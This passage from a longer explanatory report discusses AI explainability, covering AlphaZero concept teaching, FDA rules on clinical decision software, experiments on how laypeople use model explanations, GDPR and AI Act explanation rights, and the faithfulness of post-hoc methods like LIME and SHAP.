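The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The weights therefore define a quantity that is at least as large in the play AlphaZero prefers as in the play it rejects. Many lists of weights would meet this condition, so the researchers chose one with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero. For ideas that AlphaZero tries to avoid, they reversed the inequality.

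They then used two filters to discard most of the candidate concepts. A concept had to be teachable, meaning another AI system played better after training on positions that illustrated it. It also had to be new, meaning it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the idea roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board. They say it's hard to name such concepts without oversimplifying them, and they taught the concepts with examples instead of definitions.

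Their four pupils were all current or former world champions. The players first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles based on the same concepts, and finally tried new ones. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the share of puzzles in which each player found AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
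| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The four players' average score rose from 24% to about 47%. The players' scores are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for three of them and 16 for the fourth, who would then have improved by a single puzzle. No comparison group practiced without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice or easier puzzles could account for some of the improvement. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

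Even so, the AlphaZero study suggests that when a network's features match no human concept, experts can sometimes learn a new one. The conditions were very favorable, since the researchers had selected concepts that could be taught and the players were among the best in the world. The players also learned only a few of AlphaZero's concepts, not how it chooses moves in general.

Another advantage grandmasters have over doctors is that they can be fairly confident AlphaZero's strange ideas work, because AlphaZero wins. A doctor who learned every surprising pattern in the pneumonia data would have wrongly concluded that asthma protects patients.

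### Clinicians and patients in US device law

US law treats clinicians and patients differently because it expects clinicians to be able to check a program's advice. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians has not counted as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. The transcript of the FDA's current guidance in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

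1. It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables them to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

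Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026. The agency issued the current version on January 29. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions come from the statute.

Software for patients fails the third condition, however well its output is explained. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. Such software is still allowed, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some kinds. But a program could be exempt if its maker intends it for doctors and regulated as a device if its maker intends it for patients, even with the same explanation.

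The pneumonia case partly supports this distinction. Doctors who can see that a model lowers the risk for asthmatics can work out why and disregard that adjustment, while a patient might feel relieved. If a neural network displayed only a probability, even a doctor would have nothing to review.

An additive pneumonia model might still not qualify for the exemption. Under the guidance, a program that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours remains a device, although the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements on a similar program that predicts future risk in general. An article in the National Law Review notes that the agency will also consider time pressure when judging whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Deciding whether to admit someone with pneumonia is probably urgent enough to matter. The X-ray and skin models in the experiments would be devices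 in any case, because they analyze images.

The fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, but clinicians may not make use of it. The nurse schedulers spent a smaller share of their time on the schedule when they had an explanation to read. The doctors in Han and colleagues' study examined the explanations mostly by comparing them with their own knowledge of lungs. Doctors can catch a bad recommendation this way, but they can't tell whether the explanation shown is the real basis for the recommendation.

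The law's categories also match people's knowledge only roughly. A patient who has managed diabetes for 30 years may judge advice about insulin better than a dermatologist, but only the dermatologist counts as a professional. This rule helps regulators because they can establish who a program is for much more easily than what each user knows.

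## What end users can understand, and what the law entitles them to

US device law is based on the assumption that patients can't check a program's advice the way clinicians can. But whether an end user understands enough depends on what they are trying to do. Ana, the loan applicant, may want to predict how the bank's model would score an application, know when to rely on its scores, or contest or change her own result. An explanation that helps with one of these goals may not help with another.

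Predicting scores for applicants in general requires at least a rough system-level explanation. But Ana may only want to know how paying off part of her debts would change her own score. The bank could give her a web page where she changes the figures and reruns the model, which would work as well for the neural network as for the scorecard.

Relying wisely on a model means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. People do this with weather forecasts, which very few could explain. Ana mainly needs to know how often the model is wrong about people like her and whether anything about her application is unusual. Someone who knows a model's rules can sometimes foresee where they will fail, so a system-level explanation can help, but it isn't necessary.

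To contest a refusal, Ana needs to know which of her data the bank used and what counted against her. If a clerk has filed another customer's missed payments under her name, this information is enough to expose the mistake. To change the result, she needs to know what would have led to an approval. All of this concerns a single output, but she would need far more information to show that the model treats a group of people unfairly, because she would have to compare many applicants.

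### Predicting what a model will do

The best-known experiments on laypeople are now several years old. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated apartment prices, usually with a model's help. The first experiment had 1,250 participants and used apartments in New York. Some people had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The two-feature formula was $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, plus a constant.

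The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so the groups differed only in what the screen told them about the model. After ten practice apartments, participants looked at each new one, guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model. The averages for ten ordinary apartments were:

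| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
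| None | | | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, even compared with people who saw no formula, so showing the formula helped only when the model was small. The best group was still off by $132,000 on average. They were probably estimating by eye, since a calculator would have given them nearly the exact answer.

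A random forest can't be shown as a short formula, so people have to learn about it from its outputs and explanations of them. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested this on 236 people, using a forest that estimated Dutch house prices from ten features. One group saw only the estimates, and another also saw how much each feature had contributed. The other two groups saw counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the model to give a different result, here a price about €50,000 lower. A point counterfactual gives single values, such as a living area of 95 square meters, while an interval counterfactual gives ranges, such as 90 to 100 square meters.

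Participants estimated the true prices of 20 houses while seeing the forest's estimate and any explanation. For the next 20 houses, they saw neither and guessed both the true price and the forest's estimate before receiving feedback. No group was significantly better than the others at guessing the forest's estimate, so the explanations had taught people little about how the forest behaves in general.

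People shown intervals estimated the first 20 prices significantly better than people without explanations. Röber and colleagues count this as better understanding of the model, but anyone can estimate prices fairly well by staying close to a decent model's answer. Predicting the model's output is a better test of understanding, and intervals didn't help with that. The paper also calls intervals superior to the other explanations, although it found no significant differences between the explanation types.

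### Knowing when to rely on it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no sign that people who can better predict a model also use it better, though they had expected this. For ordinary apartments, people who saw the formula of a two-feature model stayed no closer to the model's predictions than people given an eight-feature model with its formula hidden. Staying closer would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were.

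Seeing a formula made people's price estimates worse for one unusual apartment. The apartment, invented for the study, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and both models priced it far too high because they added $350,000 for every bathroom. The two groups that saw a formula gave average estimates of $1.38 million and $1.48 million, compared with $1.25 million and $1.36 million for the two groups that didn't. A repeat with 750 new people and prices closer to the US median found the same pattern. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw a formula made larger errors but did not stay measurably closer to the model's prediction.

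Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked for the cause in two further experiments, already described in a 2018 version of the paper. When 1,000 people priced every apartment before seeing the model, the formulas did no harm. When 800 others saw the model from the start, the harm returned, except among those who also saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The warning result fits that idea, but the warning also told people to take the odd layout into account, so it might have prevented the harm even if distraction wasn't the cause.

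The formula distracted the participants, but the researchers had used it to design the three-bathroom apartment, after noticing how much it added for each bathroom. A system-level explanation may therefore help someone who has time to look for a model's weak points in advance, such as an auditor, and still hinder someone who glances at it while making a decision.

Explanations can also make people follow a model more without making them better judges of it. In the last part of the Dutch house-price study, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. When they could see all the features, people who had received intervals chose the AI significantly more often than people who had received no explanations, even though they were no better at predicting its estimates. Röber and colleagues didn't vary the forest's accuracy, so they can't say whether the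 extra reliance was warranted. It probably was, since people tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates. With a worse model, relying on it as often would have made their answers less accurate.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, distinguished between correct and incorrect AI advice. They asked 283 people to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a prediction, saw an AI suggestion and then predicted again. The suggestions were right in 11 of the 15 cases. One group saw no explanations. The other groups saw how much each item in the student's record counted, shown as colored highlighting, a bar chart or text.

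When the suggestion contradicted their first choice, people switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. Texts and bar charts made people much more likely to switch, even when the AI was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the texts switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. People with experience of AI were less likely to switch when the AI was wrong, but also slightly less likely to switch when it was right.

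These results are exploratory, because Spillner and colleagues changed their plans after discovering how little attention people paid. To check attention, they had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who received it failed to follow it. In almost 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and its explanation. But the instruction came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and people generally took about half as long when the AI agreed with them. Ana would presumably read more carefully if the bank had just refused her.

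Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, often to people who can't check whether the answers are right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated this situation with high-school graduates and problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Participants were split into five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answers. The second saw the full reasoning trace, the text the model produces before it answers. The third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what the big AI companies show their customers. The last two groups read arguments that a different model had written afterward, in one group only for the answer and in the other both for and against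 it.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

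Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against improve their judgment, but their figures don't support this. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation at all, and full traces led to as many correct judgments as two-sided arguments. Readers of traces accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than readers of two-sided arguments, but they were just as good at telling them apart. In both groups, the acceptance rate was about 21 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 6 points for people who saw only the answer.

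Only readers of the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. Two-sided arguments seem best for anyone who would lose more by believing a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one. But each group made only about 200 judgments, so even the largest difference in correct judgments, 6.6 points, could well be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't test whether a trace describes what the model actually computed.

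### Feeling that one understands

It is much easier to ask people whether they understand a model than to test whether they do. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts of the kind specialists use to explain models, including one about credit risk. Participants saw each chart both on its own and with instructions for reading it written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the instructions, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used such charts gained the most.

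The study didn't test what people had understood. Truss and colleagues accept that the texts may have produced an illusion of understanding, and there are signs that they did. Participants spent only about 5% longer on the pages with texts, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, so many of them probably skimmed. The texts were also partly promotional, because the researchers had told the language model to end with how the chart helps its users and to mention any gains in accuracy. The text on a chart for finding faulty circuit boards said that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That may be a good reason to trust the charts, but it doesn't explain how the model behind them works. Yet self-rated understanding rose more for this chart than for any other.

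When researchers also measure performance, they often find that people who feel they understand an AI's answer are no better at judging whether it is correct. Participants in the exam study said that the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full traces. But the arguments came from a different model, which had no part in reaching the answer. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, yet they judged 55.8% correctly in the first case and 66.7% in the second. Palod and colleagues point out that most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so people who took a confusing trace as a warning were usually right.

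A milder case appeared in the apartment experiments, where people who saw the two-feature formula said they were slightly more confident in the model than people with the hidden eight-feature model. They followed its predictions no more closely, though, and the difference in confidence disappeared in the repeat experiment.

### Contesting a credit score under the GDPR

None of these experiments asked people to contest or change a decision about themselves, although that is probably Ana's most urgent need. EU law is more specific about this need than the research is. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions that computers make without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refusal of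 credit. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its non-binding preamble.

The rule can still apply to a lender when an employee announces the result. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide about a contract. Ana's loan officer only passes on the decision that senior staff have already set for each score, so Ana's refusal would probably count as an automated decision too.

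The CJEU settled much of the argument about explanations in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The dispute continued, and a court in Vienna asked the CJEU what such information must contain.

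*CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to obtain the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and how. The CJEU held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because the GDPR requires companies to give information in a concise and intelligible form. The GDPR also lets people contest automated decisions, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU accordingly states that the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision.

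Sending Ana the parameters of the bank's neural network would therefore not be enough. The scorecard is also a formula, but its five plainly worded items would probably satisfy the CJEU, which objected to information that people can't follow. A company must explain its decision even if its model is complex, and it can't withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then balances both sides' interests.

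The judgment also suggests that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The bank could find such a counterfactual by rerunning any of its models. It could tell Ana that the network would have accepted her with debts of 38% of her income instead of 45%, even if nobody at the bank can explain the network as a whole. The GDPR therefore doesn't seem to entitle her to a system-level explanation. But the explanation must describe what the bank actually did, so the bank couldn't satisfy the GDPR with a plausible story that a language model wrote from her application form.

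A counterfactual like this is more useful for changing a result than for contesting it. Ana would notice a mistake if the bank told her to reduce debts she doesn't have, but she wouldn't learn whether 38% is a reasonable limit or whether the network disadvantages people from her part of town. US law instead requires lenders to give the specific main reasons for a refusal, and they can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. Ana would then know that her debts and missed payments counted against her, but not how much either would have to change.

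### Articles 86 and 13 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds another right. When an organization bases a decision about someone on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, that person can ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

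Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision and the GDPR's rule on automated decisions may not apply. Ana could ask what part the model's score had played if a credit officer had weighed it against a long conversation with her. Like the GDPR, the article gives her a right to an explanation of her own case, not of the whole model.

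Under the Act's general timetable, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In 2026, however, the EU agreed to postpone the rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. For the group that includes credit scoring, those rules are postponed until December 2, 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, Ana may have difficulty using it before then.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to make the system transparent enough for deployers, the organizations that use it, to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The EU has postponed this article to December 2027 as well. If Ana's bank had bought its forest from a software firm, the firm would have to give these instructions to the bank. Ana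 couldn't demand them, because Article 13 doesn't give the public a right to them. The bank might still need them to answer her, since it would struggle to explain the main elements of a decision if the firm had told it nothing about the model.

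## Partial transparency through explanations of single outputs

Partial transparency is knowledge of some of a model's parts, outputs or general features without an explanation of the whole. From an explanation of her refusal, Ana may learn why the bank's forest gave her a particular score but not how it will score her neighbor. A developer may understand only one of the forest's 500 trees. Or the bank may build a small tree that imitates the forest's scoring of every applicant but gets some of them wrong.

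The bank can explain one output of a single decision tree exactly by reading out the applicant's path. For a forest or a neural network, people usually use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model. The main worry is their faithfulness, meaning how accurately they describe what the model does.

### How LIME explains one output

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known post-hoc methods, LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model, because it only submits inputs and reads the outputs. To explain the forest's score for Ana, LIME would take four steps:

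1. Make several thousand altered copies of her application, for example with lower debts or a shorter credit history.
2. Run the forest on each copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles Ana's real application.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a short weighted sum, to the scores, so that errors on the closest copies count most.

The result might be that, for applications like Ana's, each missed payment adds nine percentage points to the risk and each extra month of savings subtracts one. Ribeiro and colleagues report that using 5,000 copies to explain one output of a 1,000-tree forest takes a laptop less than three seconds.

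In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimizes L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where the misfit L is a sum over all the copies:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The case to explain, here Ana's application |
| f | The black-box model, so f(z) is its output for z |
| g | A candidate explanation, which is itself a small model |
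| G | The family of simple models that g must come from, such as weighted sums |
| z | An altered copy of x |
| z′ | The same copy in terms that people can read |
| D(x, z) | The distance between x and the copy |
| σ | The width of the neighborhood: the larger it is, the more distant copies count |
| π_x(z) | The weight of the copy, which is 1 at x and falls toward 0 with distance |
| Ω(g) | A penalty for complexity, for example on the number of features g uses |
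| ξ(x) | The explanation that LIME returns |

In the original method, z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words of a text or patches of an image the copy keeps. For a loan application, LIME can vary the numbers themselves, and z′ can be the same as z.

### Two correct explanations of one rule

Suppose a black box takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and multiplies them, but its users don't know this. For the input (1, 3) it returns 3. To explain that output, LIME could try four copies in which each number is 0.1 higher or lower. All four are equally far from (1, 3), so they get equal weight. The best-fitting weighted sum is 3x₁ + x₂ − 3:

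| x₁ | x₂ | Black box | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.41 | 3.40 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.19 | 3.20 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.79 | 2.80 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.61 | 2.60 |

The explanation gives x₁ a weight of 3 and x₂ a weight of 1. At (3, 1), where the black box also returns 3, the same procedure gives weights of 1 and 3. Each explanation is correct near the input it explains, though someone who saw both might think one must be wrong. When x₂ is about 3, for example, an extra unit of x₁ adds about 3 to the output.

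Neither explanation shows that the black box multiplies its inputs. At (3, 1), the explanation made for (1, 3) predicts 7 instead of 3. Even together, the two explanations don't determine the rule. A black box that computed x₁x₂ + (x₁ − 1)²(x₁ − 3)² would get practically the same explanations at both points if LIME made small enough changes, but its output at (10, 10) would be 4,069 instead of 100. With explanations for a dozen more points, a reader might notice that each number's weight equals the other number, and guess the rule. That is feasible with two inputs but probably not with the bank's 60.

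SHAP, another popular method, would give yet another result. It starts from a reference input, switches the features to their actual values in every possible order, and averages what each one adds to the output. If the reference is (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ get 1.5 each, because whichever is switched second adds the whole 3. If the reference is (1, 1), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 2. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes its results should report them too. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features identically by importance.

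### Poor fits and impossible applicants

The product is an easy case because it is almost a weighted sum near any given input. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, used simple local models to explain a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points, testing them on 50 inputs for which the network was almost undecided. Over the whole neighborhood of each input, the average squared difference between the simple model's probability and the network's was 0.0536. Close to the input, where the explanation matters most, it was 0.1094, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 33 percentage points.

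The neighborhoods were wide, and only about 4% of the altered copies fell in the innermost region, so the simple models mostly fitted the area outside it. Unlike LIME, they also gave no extra weight to close copies. LIME would probably have done better, but it would have the same problem if σ were too large.

Burger also made altered copies of people in US census data by adding random noise to five numbers, and about 73% of the copies were physically impossible. This figure depends heavily on the data, because most people have neither capital gains nor capital losses. Noise around zero is negative half the time, so those two features alone make about three quarters of the copies impossible. But the bank's data would have the same weakness, since a customer with no missed payments would get copies with minus one missed payment. The forest's scores for these copies would be meaningless but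 would still affect the explanation.

Even when an explanation fits well, a different one may fit about as well. In a third experiment, Burger explained a forest's outputs for 250 people and found that different ways of making the copies changed the weights without a comparable change in the fit. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) reports that LIME's explanation can vary considerably even between repeated runs on the same case. Ana might hear on Monday that her debts mattered most and on Tuesday that her missed payments did, although neither her data nor the forest had changed.

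### Rudin's objection

Rudin thinks the trouble with post-hoc explanations goes deeper than poor settings. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that is supposed to reproduce what a black box does.
2. If it reproduced the black box perfectly, it would equal the black box, and people could use the explanation instead.
3. So an explanation that is simpler than the black box it explains must sometimes be wrong about it.
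4. People can't know for certain whether the explanation is right in a given case.
5. So they can't fully trust the explanation, or the black box on the strength of it.

Suppose the bank explains the forest's decisions with a small tree that makes the same decision for 900 of 1,000 applicants. Rudin would point out that the tree gets the forest's decision wrong for the other 100, and that an applicant who receives an explanation from the tree doesn't know whether she is one of them.

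The bank can check, though, by comparing the two models' decisions on Ana. If the tree accepts her and the forest refuses her, the tree can't explain her refusal. A 90% agreement rate may also be less impressive than it sounds. If the forest accepts 900 of the 1,000 applicants, the rule "accept everyone" agrees with it 90% of the time but explains none of the refusals.

More seriously, two models can produce the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is an analysis by the news organization ProPublica of COMPAS, the tool courts use to predict re-arrest. ProPublica approximated COMPAS's scores with a simple model that included race as a feature, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, such a model could match the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never used race. Rudin suggests calling models like this "summaries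 of predictions" instead of explanations. Comparing outputs, as the bank did for Ana, can't rule out this kind of mistake.

An accurate explanation can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and one marking the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they can't explain why the network would choose one label over the other.

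Steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute for explanations of a whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. They aim instead for faithfulness near one case, and Rudin's argument doesn't show that this is impossible. Her later paper with Zhong and Chen, *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), states that a faithful explanation needn't be complete. For example, a lender that refuses anyone who has an income below $5,000 or no job can truthfully give either reason to an applicant who meets both conditions, as long as it adds that there may be others.

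This definition is a little too loose. It counts an explanation as faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant met, even if it adds conditions that did not affect the decision. The lender could therefore tell a 20-year-old that it refuses people who earn less than $5,000 and are no older than 20. That is true, but the applicant might wait a year to reapply even though their age did not affect the decision.

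The lender can give exact reasons like these because its model consists of readable rules. LIME does not guarantee exact reasons. Zhong and colleagues describe explanations like LIME's as unfaithful, and as generally incomplete because they may name a few features that matter without showing how the model uses them. Rudin still prefers a simple model from the Rashomon set, which needs no separate explanation.

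### Useful falsehoods

Some philosophers reply that science also relies on models containing deliberate falsehoods, called idealizations. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules didn't attract one another. They do, but the effect is tiny in air at room temperature, and learning the law helps students understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes Andrés Páez, who argues that the devices people use to understand black boxes needn't represent them truthfully either.

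On this view, when LIME gives a feature a weight of zero, it is simplifying in something like the way the gas law does when it leaves out the attraction between molecules. The feature may have a small effect, but Ana can learn from its omission that it hardly matters for applications like hers. LIME's weighted sum works quite differently from the forest and sometimes disagrees with it, but on this view that isn't enough to prevent understanding. This doesn't show that any particular explanation succeeds, because a simplified model needs evidence in its favor, and methods that contradict one another so often don't provide much.

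The comparison fits the explanations of the product, since the weights 3 and 1 are useful near (1, 3). But physicists know where the gas law breaks down, for instance in highly compressed gases, and can measure by how much. Ana would get a list of weights without being told their limits. The weights would mislead her if she used them for a very different application, if they left out something she needed to know, or if she mistook them for the forest's own procedure. The bank could at least tell her the range in which they hold. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can estimate how faithful its explanation is on the altered copies and show users the result.

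### A defense from medicine

Hatherley and colleagues also argue, on more practical grounds, that explanations which only approximate a model's reasoning can still help clinicians predict how it will behave, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions.

On accuracy, Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. The radiologists' decisions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the black box alone. The study also found that experts with explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, which matters more than whether they liked the heat maps. On prediction, Hatherley and colleagues cite Wang and Yin, who found that explanations helped people foresee how a model's output would respond to changes in the input, which is a real but limited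 kind of understanding. The Dutch house-price study found no such benefit, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and the explanation.

They also ask why critics hold these methods to a higher standard than doctors, whose explanations of their own judgments often don't match how they reached them. This is a good question about justification, since a doctor who suspects pneumonia on a hunch and then finds sound evidence for it on the X-ray has a sound diagnosis. But Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a justification which isn't the real reason can't reliably guide action. Their example is a manager who rejects a proposal because he fears for his own role but blames the budget, so finding more money won't change his mind. Similarly, if the bank blamed Ana's debts when her missed payments had caused the forest's refusal, she could pay off her debts and still be refused.

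In defending post-hoc explanations, Hatherley and colleagues accept that these can encourage people to rely on a model too much, may fail to expose its use of misleading correlations, and don't show that an output is correct. They recommend countermeasures, such as making doctors record their own judgment before they see the model's. They call the explanations useful but not a "silver bullet", which seems about right for trained clinicians. Their defense gives less support to explanations for patients, who can rarely tell when to overrule a model.

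### Flu symptoms and dumbbells with arms

Creel describes more precisely what LIME reveals, using the example of a flu diagnosis for which LIME lists sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. The list gives the doctor some functional transparency, or knowledge of the system's rules, but only for this patient. It doesn't show how the network's many units produced the diagnosis, and the network never added up a short list of symptoms to reach it.

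Creel argues that a trace of the network's actual steps would be useless to the doctor, although it might help the people who maintain the system. A list of symptoms lets a doctor ask why toe injuries count as a sign of short-sightedness, but it doesn't show which part of the network to repair.

Feature visualization generates an image that the network would classify as a clear example of a label, rather than showing what the network found in a given image. Google researchers used it to produce the images of dumbbells with arms attached. As Creel describes it, they started with random noise, made two random changes to it, kept the version that the network rated as more like a dumbbell, and repeated the process. In their blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

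Test results alone would probably not have exposed this, because a network that relies on arms does well on photographs that include them. But the pictures don't show how much the network relies on arms, or whether it would fail to recognize a dumbbell on a rack. The researchers would have to test that with photographs of dumbbells on racks. The pictures also don't identify a part to fix, since many units respond to slightly different aspects of arms and weights. Creel notes that researchers usually retrain the network instead, perhaps with more photographs of dumbbells without arms.

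Creel also questions whether the arms were a mistake. People make dumbbells for lifting, so an arm could reasonably belong to the concept. The visualization revealed the association between dumbbells and arms, but the researchers themselves had to decide that it was a fault.

### Which gaps matter to whom

People who know the subject often don't need to know how a model works internally. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted it at first, and only three did after LIME had highlighted the parts of each image that mattered. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25, though none of them learned how the network detects snow.

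In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Two classifiers sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones. The first was right 94.0% of the time on posts like those in its training data and the second 88.6%, but on posts from other websites their accuracy fell to 57.3% and 69.0%. The first relied on accidental features of the data, such as the word "Posting" in message headers. After seeing explanations for a few posts, most workers correctly picked the second. So end users can also catch a bad model if common knowledge is enough to recognize a silly reason.

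Both tests involved faults that LIME can display. Ribeiro and colleagues note that it can't explain a model that labels sepia photographs as retro, because no single patch of the image is responsible for the color. LIME has a similar problem with a loan model that combines two features, because its weighted sum can't represent the combination. A credit officer who saw weights of 3 and 1 for one applicant and 1 and 3 for another might conclude that a consistent model was erratic. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists such misplaced distrust among the harms of poor explanations, along with trust in wrong answers.

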